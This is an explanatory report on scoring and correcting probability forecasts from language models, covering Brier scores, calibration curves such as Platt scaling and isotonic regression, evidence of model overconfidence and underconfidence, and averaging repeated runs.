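# Do Statistical Corrections for Human Forecasters Work on AI Forecasters?

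## How probability forecasts are scored and how human forecasts are corrected

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probability of a future event by weighing evidence rather than by extending a statistical series. Psychologists have catalogued the errors people make in these forecasts, and statisticians have developed corrections for them. Language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, now answer the same kinds of questions. A typical question, from *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), is whether the March 2026 report on US consumer prices will show a rise of at least 4.0% from a year earlier.

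Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance, and someone has to set a budget based on that number. They could use 70% as it is, raise it to 78% because forecasters often hedge, or lower it to 60% because forecasters are often overconfident. They could also ask the model four more times and average the five answers. All of these approaches have precedents in research on human forecasters, but they give different results. Which correction to apply, if any, depends on the kind of error the model makes, and identifying that error requires scoring many of its forecasts.

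### The Brier score

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the Brier score, which most forecasting research still uses. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions, so lower scores are better.

Take three questions. A forecaster says 70% and the event happens, says 20% and the event does not happen, says 90% and the event does not happen. The squared differences are 0.3² = 0.09, 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.9² = 0.81, and their average is 0.31. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. So two decent forecasts and one confident miss come out worse than no knowledge at all. Had the forecaster said 60% on the last question, the average would have been 0.16. (Brier's own version adds up the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", so it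 runs from 0 to 2, and its values are twice the modern ones.)

The squaring has a purpose. If events of a certain kind happen with probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot affect the last term. The term before it is zero only when p equals q, so a forecaster cannot expect to score better by reporting a probability higher or lower than the one they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

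The formula also shows why a Brier score means little unless you know which questions it came from. It is easy to score well on rare events. If 5% of the events happen, saying 5% every time scores under 0.05. In the test set of Turtel and colleagues, 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster who always gave that base rate (how often events of the kind in question have happened) would score 0.204. The model they started from, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.186 before they trained it to forecast. That is 0.064 better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%, but only 0.018 better than always giving the base rate.

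### Calibration, discrimination and log-odds

Suppose a forecaster makes 20 forecasts, ten of 60% and ten of 40%. Eight of the events given 60% happen, as do two of those given 40%, so the Brier score is 0.20. The forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones fairly well, but the probabilities were too close to 50%, since events given 60% happened 80% of the time.

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events with a forecast of about 0.80 should happen about 80% of the time (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020, *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*). Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not, regardless of the probability scale. The usual measure is the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event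 that did not, with a tie counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The timid forecaster's AUC is 0.80. A forecaster who gives the base rate on every question can have perfect calibration but an AUC of 0.5.

Dimitriadis and colleagues separate miscalibration from discrimination in the Brier score. They find the rising curve that best maps stated probabilities to observed frequencies, then use it to adjust the forecasts and score them again. For the timid forecaster, the curve turns 60% into 80% and 40% into 20%, and the score falls from 0.20 to 0.16. Miscalibration therefore accounts for 0.04, which is the most that recalibration can remove. Always forecasting the base rate, here 50%, scores 0.25, so discrimination lowers the score by 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. Together, these parts give the original score, 0.04 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.20.

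A strictly increasing correction cannot change the AUC, because the AUC depends only on which of two events has the higher forecast probability, and the correction preserves that order. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) gives a short proof of this and concludes that, in practice, calibration is fixable but discrimination is hard to improve. The proof does not cover corrections that also use other facts about the question. For example, applying one curve to elections and another to share prices can reorder events across the two groups, because it uses information that the forecast probabilities alone don't contain.

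Calibration is also hard to measure. The common method sorts forecasts into bins and compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that happened. Dimitriadis and colleagues did this for one season of rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, and got drastically different charts with 9, 10 and 11 bins. There is reason for the same caution about a calibration chart based on a hundred or so forecasts from a language model.

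Most corrections operate on log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), rather than on the probability itself. On this scale 50% is zero, 70% is 0.85, 90% is 2.20 and 99% is 4.60. Probabilities below 50% have matching negative values, so 30% is −0.85. The step from 90% to 99% is much larger than the step from 50% to 59%, as it should be, because it takes much more evidence. Log-odds can also be stretched or shifted by any amount and still convert back to a probability between 0 and 1.

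The budget-setter's options are simple operations on log-odds. Multiplying the log-odds of a 70% forecast by 1.5 raises the forecast to 78%, and multiplying them by 0.5 lowers it to 60%. Subtracting 0.5 lowers it to 59%, the kind of change that would offset a habit of giving too high a probability to whatever the question asks about. All three operations preserve the order of the forecasts.

### Bias, noise and missing information

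Calibration and discrimination describe how a set of forecasts performed, but not what caused the errors. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) attribute error to the three components in the title, which they explain with a game. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters state the probability of two heads. Without further information, the right answer is 25%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875.

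- *Information* is the part of the forecast's movement that follows the outcome. A forecaster who sees the first toss says 0% after tails and 50% after heads. The score improves to 0.125. The error that remains comes from missing information, namely the second toss.
- *Bias* is a systematic tilt. A forecaster who believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, and who sees neither toss, says 36% in every round. The score is 0.20.
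- *Noise* is scatter unrelated to the outcome. A forecaster who sees the toss of some other coin, and mistakes it for the first toss, also says 0% or 50%. These answers average 25%, so they have no tilt, but the score is 0.25, worse than that of the forecaster who saw nothing.

In their full model, Satopää and colleagues assume each forecaster has a hidden running total of signals about the event. Bias is the difference between the average of that total and the average it should have, information is how much the total varies with the outcome, and noise is the remaining variation. They estimate all three from many forecasts on many events. They consider it "arguably impossible" to tell bias from noise for a single event, so nobody can tell from the 70% inflation forecast alone which of the two affected it.

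Distinguishing bias, noise and missing information matters because each has a different remedy. Subtracting a known bias corrects it, and averaging independent forecasts reduces noise. Missing information requires more evidence or another forecaster who has it, because fitting a correction curve to past forecasts can't supply it.

A language model's forecasts can contain two kinds of noise. If a model is asked the same question five times, its answers may range from 60% to 80%, and that spread is visible noise. The second kind doesn't show up when the question is repeated. The forecaster with the wrong coin would give the same answer every time, and a model that relies on an irrelevant news story in every run has the same kind of noise. Averaging the model's runs does not reduce it.

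### How a language model produces a forecast

A developer first trains the model to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of documents. The training cutoff is the date after which the collection contains little or no text. The developer then post-trains the model to shape how it answers users. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models generally assign well-calibrated probabilities to the next fragment before post-training, and post-training significantly degrades this calibration.

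Most forecasting studies use the probability the model writes in its answer, not its internal probabilities. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that without special training, these written values bunch on a few points of the scale and separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones less well than its internal probabilities do. Earlier research had found that the written values were better calibrated than the internal ones in post-trained models. Both findings can hold because calibration is a different property from the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Both concern a model's confidence in its own answers, so applying them to forecasts of future events is an inference. If forecasts do bunch in this way, that limits correction, because when a model gives 70% for thirty different events, a correction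 curve moves all thirty to the same new value.

A model with a training cutoff in the past also needs recent news. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that follows the usual steps. A model turns the question into search queries, including some on sub-questions such as campaign finances in an election. News services return articles, a model discards the irrelevant ones and summarizes the rest, and the forecasting model reads the summaries, reasons in writing and states a probability. The system then averages several such forecasts after dropping the extremes. To test it on events already decided, Halawi and colleagues used only articles published before a chosen date. This was a precaution against leakage, which occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the model.

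A run is one independent answer to a question. Runs differ because the software picks each next piece of text partly at random. Turtel and colleagues took five runs per question. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuum from a single bare prompt to a system that searches, calls tools and revises its estimate. "The model's forecast" can mean the output at either end, and a correction fitted at one end may not work at the other.

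Many tests of these systems use *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecasts are submitted. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and others from data series such as share prices and counts of protests. The benchmark issues new questions every two weeks and compares models with the general public and with superforecasters, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments.

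The AI forecasters that might need correcting are no longer weak. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though the institute was extrapolating from superforecasters' predictions last collected in 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) used new human forecasts and also found no statistically significant difference. Ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be significant. The leading system on ForecastBench in July, from the company Cassi AI, already combined forecasts from several models and had another model weigh their reasoning, so adjusting its output would mean correcting forecasts that had already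 been corrected once.

### The human corrections and what they assume

Five corrections are common in research on human forecasters. Recalibration adjusts forecasts using a curve fitted to past forecasts and outcomes, and is meant to correct systematic misuse of the probability scale, such as overconfidence. Averaging several forecasts is meant to reduce noise. Extremizing moves an average further from 50% to counter the excess caution that arises when each forecaster has only part of the evidence. Reference-class forecasting starts from the record of similar past cases to counter people's habit of treating a case as unique and ignoring its base rate. Bias training teaches forecasters to recognize common reasoning errors in their own thinking.

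The idea of correcting probability forecasts afterwards is as old as the Brier score. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that when the forecaster had stated 80% or more, it rained about half the time. He concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale. This adjustment helps only if the forecaster keeps making the same mistake, which has to be checked again for AI forecasters. A correction developed for people works on a language model if the model makes the same error in the same direction, and consistently enough that a correction learned on old questions fits new ones.

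The mildest case is when the model doesn't make the error that a correction targets. If a model returns 70% in all five runs, averaging them costs a little money and doesn't change the forecast. If it already starts from the base rate, reminding it to do so is probably redundant.

If a model's forecasts are too extreme, the correction used for groups of people makes them worse. Suppose that events to which the model gives 70% happen 60% of the time. By the formula above, its avoidable loss is (0.70 − 0.60)² = 0.01 per question. Someone who assumes that the model's forecasts are too cautious, as those of groups of people are, might raise 70% to 78%. That would more than triple the loss, to 0.032.

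Stability is the easiest condition to overlook, because a correction always looks good on the data used to fit it. A developer may replace a model within months, and the new version can have different biases. A new prompt or a different news search can also change the biases of the old version. Even when the model and its setup stay fixed, the questions change. In the training data of Turtel and colleagues, 27% of events happened, and a curve fitted to such data can lower forecasts partly because most of the events didn't happen. On a set in which half the events happen, the same curve may make good forecasts worse.

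## Correcting probabilities with a curve fitted to past forecasts

Recalibration turns Brier's advice to adjust the scale into a routine. A developer collects forecasts whose outcomes have come in, finds the function that best maps the stated probabilities to what happened, and passes new forecasts through it. The most common function works on log-odds and has two adjustable numbers:

logit(p′) = a · logit(p) + b

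Here logit(p) is the log-odds of the stated probability, p′ is the corrected probability, a is the slope and b is the intercept. This method is called Platt scaling. Software searches for the slope and intercept that would have given the past forecasts the best score. The score is usually log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Log loss penalizes a confident miss more heavily than the Brier score does. A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 leave every forecast unchanged. To correct a new forecast, the developer multiplies its log-odds by a, adds b and converts the result back to a probability.

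### What the slope and the intercept repair

The slope corrects forecasts that are too far from 50% or too close to it. Suppose that events given 90% happen 75% of the time, and events given 10% happen 25% of the time. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and 75% means odds of 3 to 1. Taking the square root of 9 gives 3 and halves the logarithm of the odds, so a slope of 0.5 with no intercept corrects both forecasts exactly. This lowers the expected Brier score on these questions from 0.21 to 0.1875. Forecasts that are too close to 50% need a slope above 1. The timid forecaster described earlier, whose 60% forecasts came true 80% of the time, needs a slope of 3.4.

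The intercept is the part of the curve that can offset a yes-bias, because it corrects forecasts that are all too high or all too low. Suppose that events given 80%, 50% and 20% happen 67%, 33% and 11% of the time. In each case the true odds are half the stated odds. Halving the odds subtracts 0.69 from the log-odds, so an intercept of −0.69 with a slope of 1 corrects all three forecasts.

Both of these curves turn 80% into 67%, so someone who looks only at events a model gave high probabilities can't tell which curve it needs, and may call the model overconfident in either case. The curves differ on unlikely events, where the slope of 0.5 raises 20% to 33%, while the intercept of −0.69 lowers it to 11%. A forecast of 50% has log-odds of zero, so multiplying by a slope leaves it at 50%. If events given 50% happen 80% of the time, only an intercept will help.

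Real forecasts usually need some of each. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) put 300 questions from Kalshi, a regulated US prediction market, to five models. Events that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave about a 5% chance happened 19% of the time, and events it gave about a 95% chance happened 70% of the time. Fitting the two-number curve to all ten of Nel's probability bands for this model gives a slope of about 0.48 and an intercept of about −0.28. The curve turns 90% into 68%, 50% into 43% and 10% into 21%. It lowers the Brier score from 0.227 to about 0.215, though this was measured on the same questions used to fit the curve. Forecasting the base rate of 40% for every question would have scored 0.24. Even with 300 questions, the slope estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.09.

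### Isotonic regression and its need for data

Platt scaling fits a curve with only two parameters, so it can't correct every pattern of miscalibration. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was close to perfectly calibrated for forecasts up to about 70% but much less so above that. In the same tests, events that Qwen3-32B forecast as nearly certain happened half the time, though the models were generally fairly well calibrated below 10%. To leave a forecast of 5% unchanged and lower 95% to 50%, Platt scaling needs a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −1.47. But that curve also lowers a forecast of 50% to 19%, which may introduce a new error.

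Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher stated probability should never receive a lower corrected one. Dimitriadis and colleagues used the same rising curve to separate miscalibration from discrimination. The method sorts past forecasts from lowest to highest and calculates how often the events happened at each level. Where the frequency drops as the forecasts rise, it merges the neighboring groups and gives them their average frequency. Suppose equal numbers of forecasts at 60%, 70% and 80% came true 50%, 65% and 55% of the time. The 60% forecasts become 50%, and the other two groups merge and become 60%. The resulting curve rises in steps and can follow a bend anywhere on the scale.

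Isotonic regression sets each step using only the forecasts near it, whereas all the forecasts help to set a slope and an intercept. If 30 past forecasts support a step and the true frequency is 70%, the observed frequency has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. The highest and lowest steps are the riskiest. If the five highest forecasts in the fitting data all came true, isotonic regression raises them to 100%, and the first miss at that level gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log loss. A few hundred resolved forecasts are usually too few for isotonic regression, but with a few thousand, its extra flexibility can be worth having.

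### The record with people

When several people answer the same question, the curve can correct each forecast before averaging or correct the average, and the order matters when averaging probabilities. Suppose two forecasters say 90% and 50%, and the curve has a slope of 2. Correcting first gives 99% and 50%, which average 74%, while averaging first gives 70%, which the curve raises to 84%. Averaging log-odds instead gives the same answer in either order, provided everyone has the same curve. Turner, Steyvers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, compared several methods. Among those with one curve for everybody, the best corrected the individual forecasts and then averaged their log-odds, which reduced the Brier score by about a quarter compared with simple averaging. Letting the curve vary from person to person added little.

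Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating Probabilistic Forecasts to Improve Their Accuracy*, extended the idea beyond yes-or-no events. They used forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, who assigned probabilities to several ranges of an economic figure, and recalibrated the whole distribution with a single fitted number. Fitting that number to the data determines whether the correction sharpens or flattens the forecasts, so nobody has to assume the direction in advance.

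The direction does vary among people, who tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have known about this pattern, called the hard-easy effect, since the 1970s. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) consider its simplest explanation to be statistical. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and responds to difficulty less than accuracy does. Accuracy therefore falls further than confidence as questions get harder, which produces overconfidence, and rises further as they get easier, which produces underconfidence. Vanity or wishful thinking may add to the effect, but it would arise without them.

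Part of the effect can also come from how a researcher sorts the questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster might be 70% sure of each of 100 answers and get 70 right. If a researcher then labels the 30 misses "hard", the forecaster looks overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the rest. A sound test therefore needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on which questions the forecaster got right.

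### Which way language models err

Most of the studies find overconfidence. Lu found it in 12 models on 464 Metaculus questions, mainly for events the models considered likely, and Nel found it in all five models on Kalshi. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found it in all six models tested on whether particular scientific advances would happen by a given date. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) instead found underconfidence in four models that searched the web before each match. The results these models rated most likely happened more often than their probabilities implied. Michael and colleagues found both errors in 11 models answering general questions.

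The table uses expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency across bins of forecasts. ECE measures the size of the miscalibration but not its direction.

| Study | Models | Questions | Share right | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu | 12, including o3 and GPT-4.1 | 464 from Metaculus | not comparable | Overconfident on likely events |
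| Nel | 5, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 300 from Kalshi | 64–69% | Overconfident by 5 to 16 points |
| Wu and colleagues, yes or no | 6, including GPT-5.4 | up to 6,411 on scientific advances | 45–53% | Overconfident, ECE 0.16–0.31 |
| Wu and colleagues, four options | the same 6 | up to 4,128 on how an advance would come about | 43–79% | Two models well calibrated, four with ECE of at least 0.2 |
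| Ding and colleagues | 4, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | 104 matches, three outcomes each | 65–68% | Underconfident, ECE 0.07–0.12 |
| Michael and colleagues | 11, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 6,300 general questions | 79% | Overconfident when hard, underconfident when easy |

GPT-5.2's Brier score and ECE in the Kalshi test are less reliable than the evidence that it was overconfident. The prompt asked for each model's confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one figure below 50%, so it was evidently stating its confidence in whichever answer it chose. Nel scored those figures as probabilities of "yes", which largely explains the model's poor Brier score of 0.433 and ECE of 0.395. A curve fitted to them would slope the wrong way, because many of the highest figures accompanied confident answers of "no". The overconfidence in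 the table comes from a safer comparison, between average confidence in the chosen answer and the share of answers that were right. GPT-5.2 was 80% confident on average and right 65% of the time. That gap is clear, but it is slightly smaller than Qwen3-235B's and gives little support to Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning damages calibration.

The World Cup result is weaker evidence of a general tendency than results from four independent models would be. The models chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and their probabilities had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the betting market's, so the test is close to one forecaster on one tournament. With 104 matches and about two-thirds of the picks correct, the share of correct picks has a standard error of nearly 5 percentage points. The market looked underconfident too, since teams it gave about a 62% chance won 78% of the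 time. As Ding and colleagues point out, the tournament had slightly fewer upsets than the odds implied. A curve fitted to these forecasts would have a slope above 1 and would make the models' forecasts for the next tournament more extreme, but the favorites there may do no better than their odds.

The scientific forecasts have a different problem, which is low accuracy. No model got more than 53% of the yes-or-no questions right, while always answering "no" would have got 57% right. When forecasts barely separate the events that happen from those that don't, the best slope is close to zero, and the curve moves every forecast close to the base rate. This removes the overconfidence but also discards nearly all the information in the original forecasts.

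### How far difficulty explains the conflict

Difficulty alone can change the direction of a model's error. The cleanest test of this is a task that Michael and colleagues built for the purpose. A model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The true probability comes from US life tables. Changing the margin changes only the difficulty, and this measure of difficulty doesn't depend on which answers a model got right. With a margin of one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2% when the true figure was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

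The scientific questions fit this pattern. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were well calibrated on the multiple-choice questions, where they got 79% and 70% right, but overconfident on the yes-or-no questions, where they did no better than chance. The four models that scored lower on the multiple-choice questions were poorly calibrated on those too.

Difficulty may partly explain why the models erred in opposite directions on Kalshi and the World Cup, even though they got about two-thirds right on both. The matches were easier when judged against blind guessing, which gets half the Kalshi questions right but only a third of the matches. The World Cup models could also look up betting odds, while the Kalshi models received only the question and its description. The run of favorites winning may also have contributed to the contrast.

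The difficulty of the questions doesn't explain why models differ on the same questions. On Kalshi, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 64% right and was overconfident by 9 points, while Qwen3-235B got 66% right and was overconfident by 16. Difficulty also doesn't explain the effect of the prompt. Lu gave the models the same questions and news articles a second time, but asked them to write a script in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome. Two Claude Sonnet models then gave about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. A curve that lowered these models' high forecasts under the ordinary prompt would make their forecasts worse under the script prompt.

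The hard-easy effect also seems to be shrinking. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence grows as the life-table questions get harder. A score of 0 means that confidence falls in step with accuracy, and 1 means that confidence doesn't change at all. Claude Haiku 3, an older and smaller model, scored almost exactly 1. The six ordinary chat models averaged 0.73, and the five models that reason at length before answering averaged 0.17. The improvement may not fully carry over to elections or wars, because life expectancy is an unusually orderly subject and the models may have seen the life tables in training. Even so, these results make it risky to assume that a recent model has as strong a hard-easy effect as an older one. The most recent models in the table, from mid-2026, appear only in the World Cup study, which is weak evidence about the direction in which later models will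 err.

### Curves fitted to model forecasts

In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) compared the two standard curves with their own method, described below, using questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. They fitted Platt scaling to 1,917 questions resolved between April and July 2025 and tested all the methods on 1,614 questions resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The table gives Brier scores on the later set.

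| Model | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression | Beta-Bernoulli calibrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.125 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.138 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.142 | 0.137 | 0.133 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.151 | 0.141 | 0.137 |

Both curves helped every model here and helped the weakest most. Qwen3-8B trailed Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.039 before correction and by 0.012 after isotonic regression, so about two-thirds of the gap was miscalibration that a curve could remove. The rest reflects a difference in discrimination, which the curves barely changed. Claude's AUC stayed at about 0.72 and Qwen3-8B's at about 0.63.

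The advantage of isotonic regression over Platt scaling may be partly due to how Dai and colleagues set up Platt scaling. They applied the slope and intercept to the stated probability instead of its log-odds. On log-odds, a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 would leave good forecasts unchanged, but no slope and intercept can do this when applied to the probability itself. The weakness shows in a version of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had already trained on the outcomes of forecasts. Its ECE was already fairly low at 0.046, and this form of Platt scaling raised it to 0.061.

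#### A separate offset for each source

A single curve treats a question about a share price like one about an election. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried a compromise on a forecasting system that searches the web and updates a written summary of the evidence as it goes. The questions came from ForecastBench, which draws on nine sources. All nine share a slope and an intercept, and each source s also has an offset of its own:

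logit(p′) = a · logit(p) + b + δₛ

The fitting procedure adds a penalty equal to the sum of the squared offsets. A source therefore gets a large offset only if its data justify one, and a source with few questions stays close to the shared curve.

With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no overall gain distinguishable from chance. Preliminary tests on another model, Kimi K2.5, were more encouraging. These were scored on the Brier Index, which is 100 times one minus the square root of the Brier score, so higher is better. Ordinary Platt scaling added 0.7 points when the model could see the crowd's forecast on market questions and 1.5 points when it couldn't. With the offsets, the gains were 1.0 and 1.8 points. At a Brier score of around 0.09, one point on the index is worth about 0.006 in Brier score, so the offsets contributed roughly 0.002. The gains were smaller when the model saw the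 crowd's forecast because that forecast had already pulled it toward a sensible answer.

Murphy warns that these estimates "may be optimistic" and do not establish how the curve would perform on unseen questions. Murphy corrected each forecast with a curve fitted to all the others, but the same question can appear in the data several times, with different forecast dates or with outcomes 7, 30 and 90 days ahead. If a share price rose over 30 days, it is more likely to have risen over 90, so removing only the 90-day forecast leaves strong evidence about its outcome in the fitting data.

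The offsets also cannot fully correct some errors, because an offset moves every forecast from a source in the same direction. Murphy gives the example of forecasts that were overconfident on Polymarket questions and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a collection of economic and other data series. An offset can replace a change of slope if nearly all of a source's forecasts lie on the same side of 50%. If they lie on both sides, correcting overconfidence requires lowering the high forecasts and raising the low ones, which only a separate slope for that source can do. The example is also weak evidence about language models, because a simple statistical tool produced the DBnomics forecasts without the model's involvement.

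#### The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator

Dai and colleagues propose replacing the curve with a small language model of about a billion parameters. The small model takes both the question and the larger model's forecast as input, so it can correct a 70% forecast about an election differently from a 70% forecast about a company. It can therefore improve discrimination, which no single rising curve can do. It raised the AUC of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.723 to 0.742.

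The calibrator outputs a distribution over possible probabilities. In the simplest version this is a Beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1 and is defined by two numbers, α and β. The corrected forecast is the distribution's mean, α/(α + β), and the width shows how uncertain that forecast is. The working version blends five such distributions. The calibrator can't learn the width from outcomes alone. A Beta distribution with α = 3 and β = 2 has the same 60% mean as a much narrower one with α = 30 and β = 20, so both receive the same log loss whatever happens. Dai and colleagues therefore also train the calibrator on the spread of human forecasts for each question. On Metaculus this is the range of probabilities that people gave. Polymarket doesn't publish individual forecasts, so they substituted the range of market prices over time, which measures how much opinion moved rather than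 how much people disagreed. The calibrator needs these human data only for training. The resulting width was a better guide to the size of the forecasting errors than the larger models' stated confidence.

The calibrator that used both outcomes and human forecasts had the best Brier score for all four models in the table, though the human forecasts contributed little of the gain. Adding them to the outcomes lowered the score by 0.001 to 0.003, while scores varied by up to 0.005 between training runs. Reading the question seems to matter more. Without any forecast from a larger model, the calibrator scored 0.140, about as well as Llama-3.3-70B after recalibration. So on these questions, a small model that has learned which kinds of question usually end in "yes" can nearly match a much larger model's corrected forecasts. Adding Claude's forecasts improved the score to about 0.125. The human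 crowd scored 0.061, so where a crowd forecast exists for a question, it is a far better starting point than any of these corrections.

### What one curve can do

A single curve corrects a model's average error at each level of probability. This is sometimes enough even when the direction of the error changes. In the life-table test, a curve with a slope of about 2.3 and an intercept of about −0.8 would turn the average of 34.2% into 9.6% and the average of 80.5% into 92.0%. This works because the models gave lower probabilities on the harder questions, though not low enough, and the curve can stretch those differences.

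A fitted curve fails when events given the same probability happen at different rates in different subjects. Suppose a model gives 80% to a hundred events in politics, of which 67 happen, and to a hundred in sports, of which 94 happen. Overall, about 80% happen, so a calibration chart of the pooled forecasts looks perfect and the fitted curve doesn't change them. But the politics forecasts need a slope of 0.5 and the sports forecasts a slope of 2. Leaving both uncorrected adds 0.019 to the average Brier score, more than Platt scaling removed for Claude Sonnet 4. Curves fitted on Metaculus and Polymarket questions can also make calibration worse on other platforms, as both standard curves did for two Qwen models on Kalshi.

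Fitting a separate curve for each subject quickly leaves too little data per curve. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, tested six models on 3,000 Polymarket questions without letting them search for news, and found that scores varied far more between subjects than between versions of Claude. But only 34 of those questions were about geopolitics and came from after the models' training cutoffs. With 34 forecasts spread like those of Claude Opus 4.5 on Kalshi, the standard error of a fitted slope would be about 0.26, so an estimate of 0.5 would be compatible with true slopes from about 0 to 1.

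A subject's curve also may not carry over to a new version of the model. On those 34 questions, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102, its best in any subject with at least 20 questions, while the later Opus 4.6 had 0.229, its worst. This doesn't prove that the two versions need different curves, because such small samples exaggerate differences and a Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. But it does give a developer reason to refit the curve for each new version, starting with one slope and intercept shared across subjects. A subject's curve should then depart from the shared one only as far as that subject's resolved forecasts justify. Murphy's penalized offsets do this, but the slope should be free to vary as well.

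## Averaging forecasts from copies of one model or from several models

A recalibration curve can't remove random scatter from forecasts, but averaging several forecasts of the same question can reduce it. Averaging works for people because they make different mistakes. For example, if one forecaster reads too much into a poll and another overlooks it, one forecast is too high and the other too low, so their errors partly cancel. But if both have read the same misleading article, they are wrong in the same direction, and so is their average.

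Suppose that each forecaster's errors average zero and have variance σ², and that the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r. The average of n forecasts then has an error variance of

σ² · [r + (1 − r)/n].

Adding forecasters shrinks (1 − r)/n toward zero but leaves r untouched. The table shows how much of a single forecaster's error variance remains.

| Forecasts averaged | r = 0.2 | r = 0.8 |
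|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 47% | 87% |
| 5 | 36% | 84% |
| 10 | 28% | 82% |
| Unlimited | 20% | 80% |

Five forecasters are therefore worth 2.8 independent ones when r is 0.2, but only 1.2 when r is 0.8.

On any one question, the average of several forecasts has a lower (better) Brier score than the forecasts have on average, and the difference equals their variance, a measure of how much they disagree. Suppose three forecasts are 60%, 70% and 80%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores average 0.097, while the averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.090. The difference of 0.007 is the variance of the three forecasts. Because variance is never negative, the averaged forecast can't score worse than the individual forecasts do on average, though it can score worse than the best of them.

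This guarantee applies to averaging probabilities, but not to averaging log-odds. If two forecasts are 99% and 50% and the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores average 0.62. Averaging the probabilities gives 74.5% and a score of 0.56, but averaging the log-odds gives 91% and a score of 0.83. Murphy still prefers log-odds averaging on ForecastBench, based on its results there rather than a proof.

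A developer can build a crowd from language models in three ways, which cancel different errors:

- *Repeated runs of one model* cancel only errors that vary from run to run, such as a slip in the reasoning or an odd set of search results.
- *Several estimates in one answer* offer less variety, because they usually rest on the same evidence and the model writes each one with the earlier ones already on the page.
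- *Different models* can also cancel errors peculiar to one model's training, but not the errors that all the models share.

### Repeated runs of one model

Recent systems often give nearly the same forecast each time they are run on the same question. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes five runs of a complete forecasting system on 50 Polymarket questions. With GPT-5.4, the standard deviation of a question's five forecasts averaged 0.041, or about 4 percentage points. Averaging runs can lower the Brier score by at most the variance of the forecasts, which is about 0.002 here (0.041 squared), or somewhat more if a few questions had much wider spreads.

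Two other studies had similar results. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a model made three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance was between responses rather than between repeated calls for the same response. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), models ranked business ventures by their prospects. Combining ten runs of the same model barely improved the rankings, on average across four models. If the runs' errors had a correlation of 0.9, a value described as plausible in the paper, ten runs would be equivalent to only 1.1 independent forecasts.

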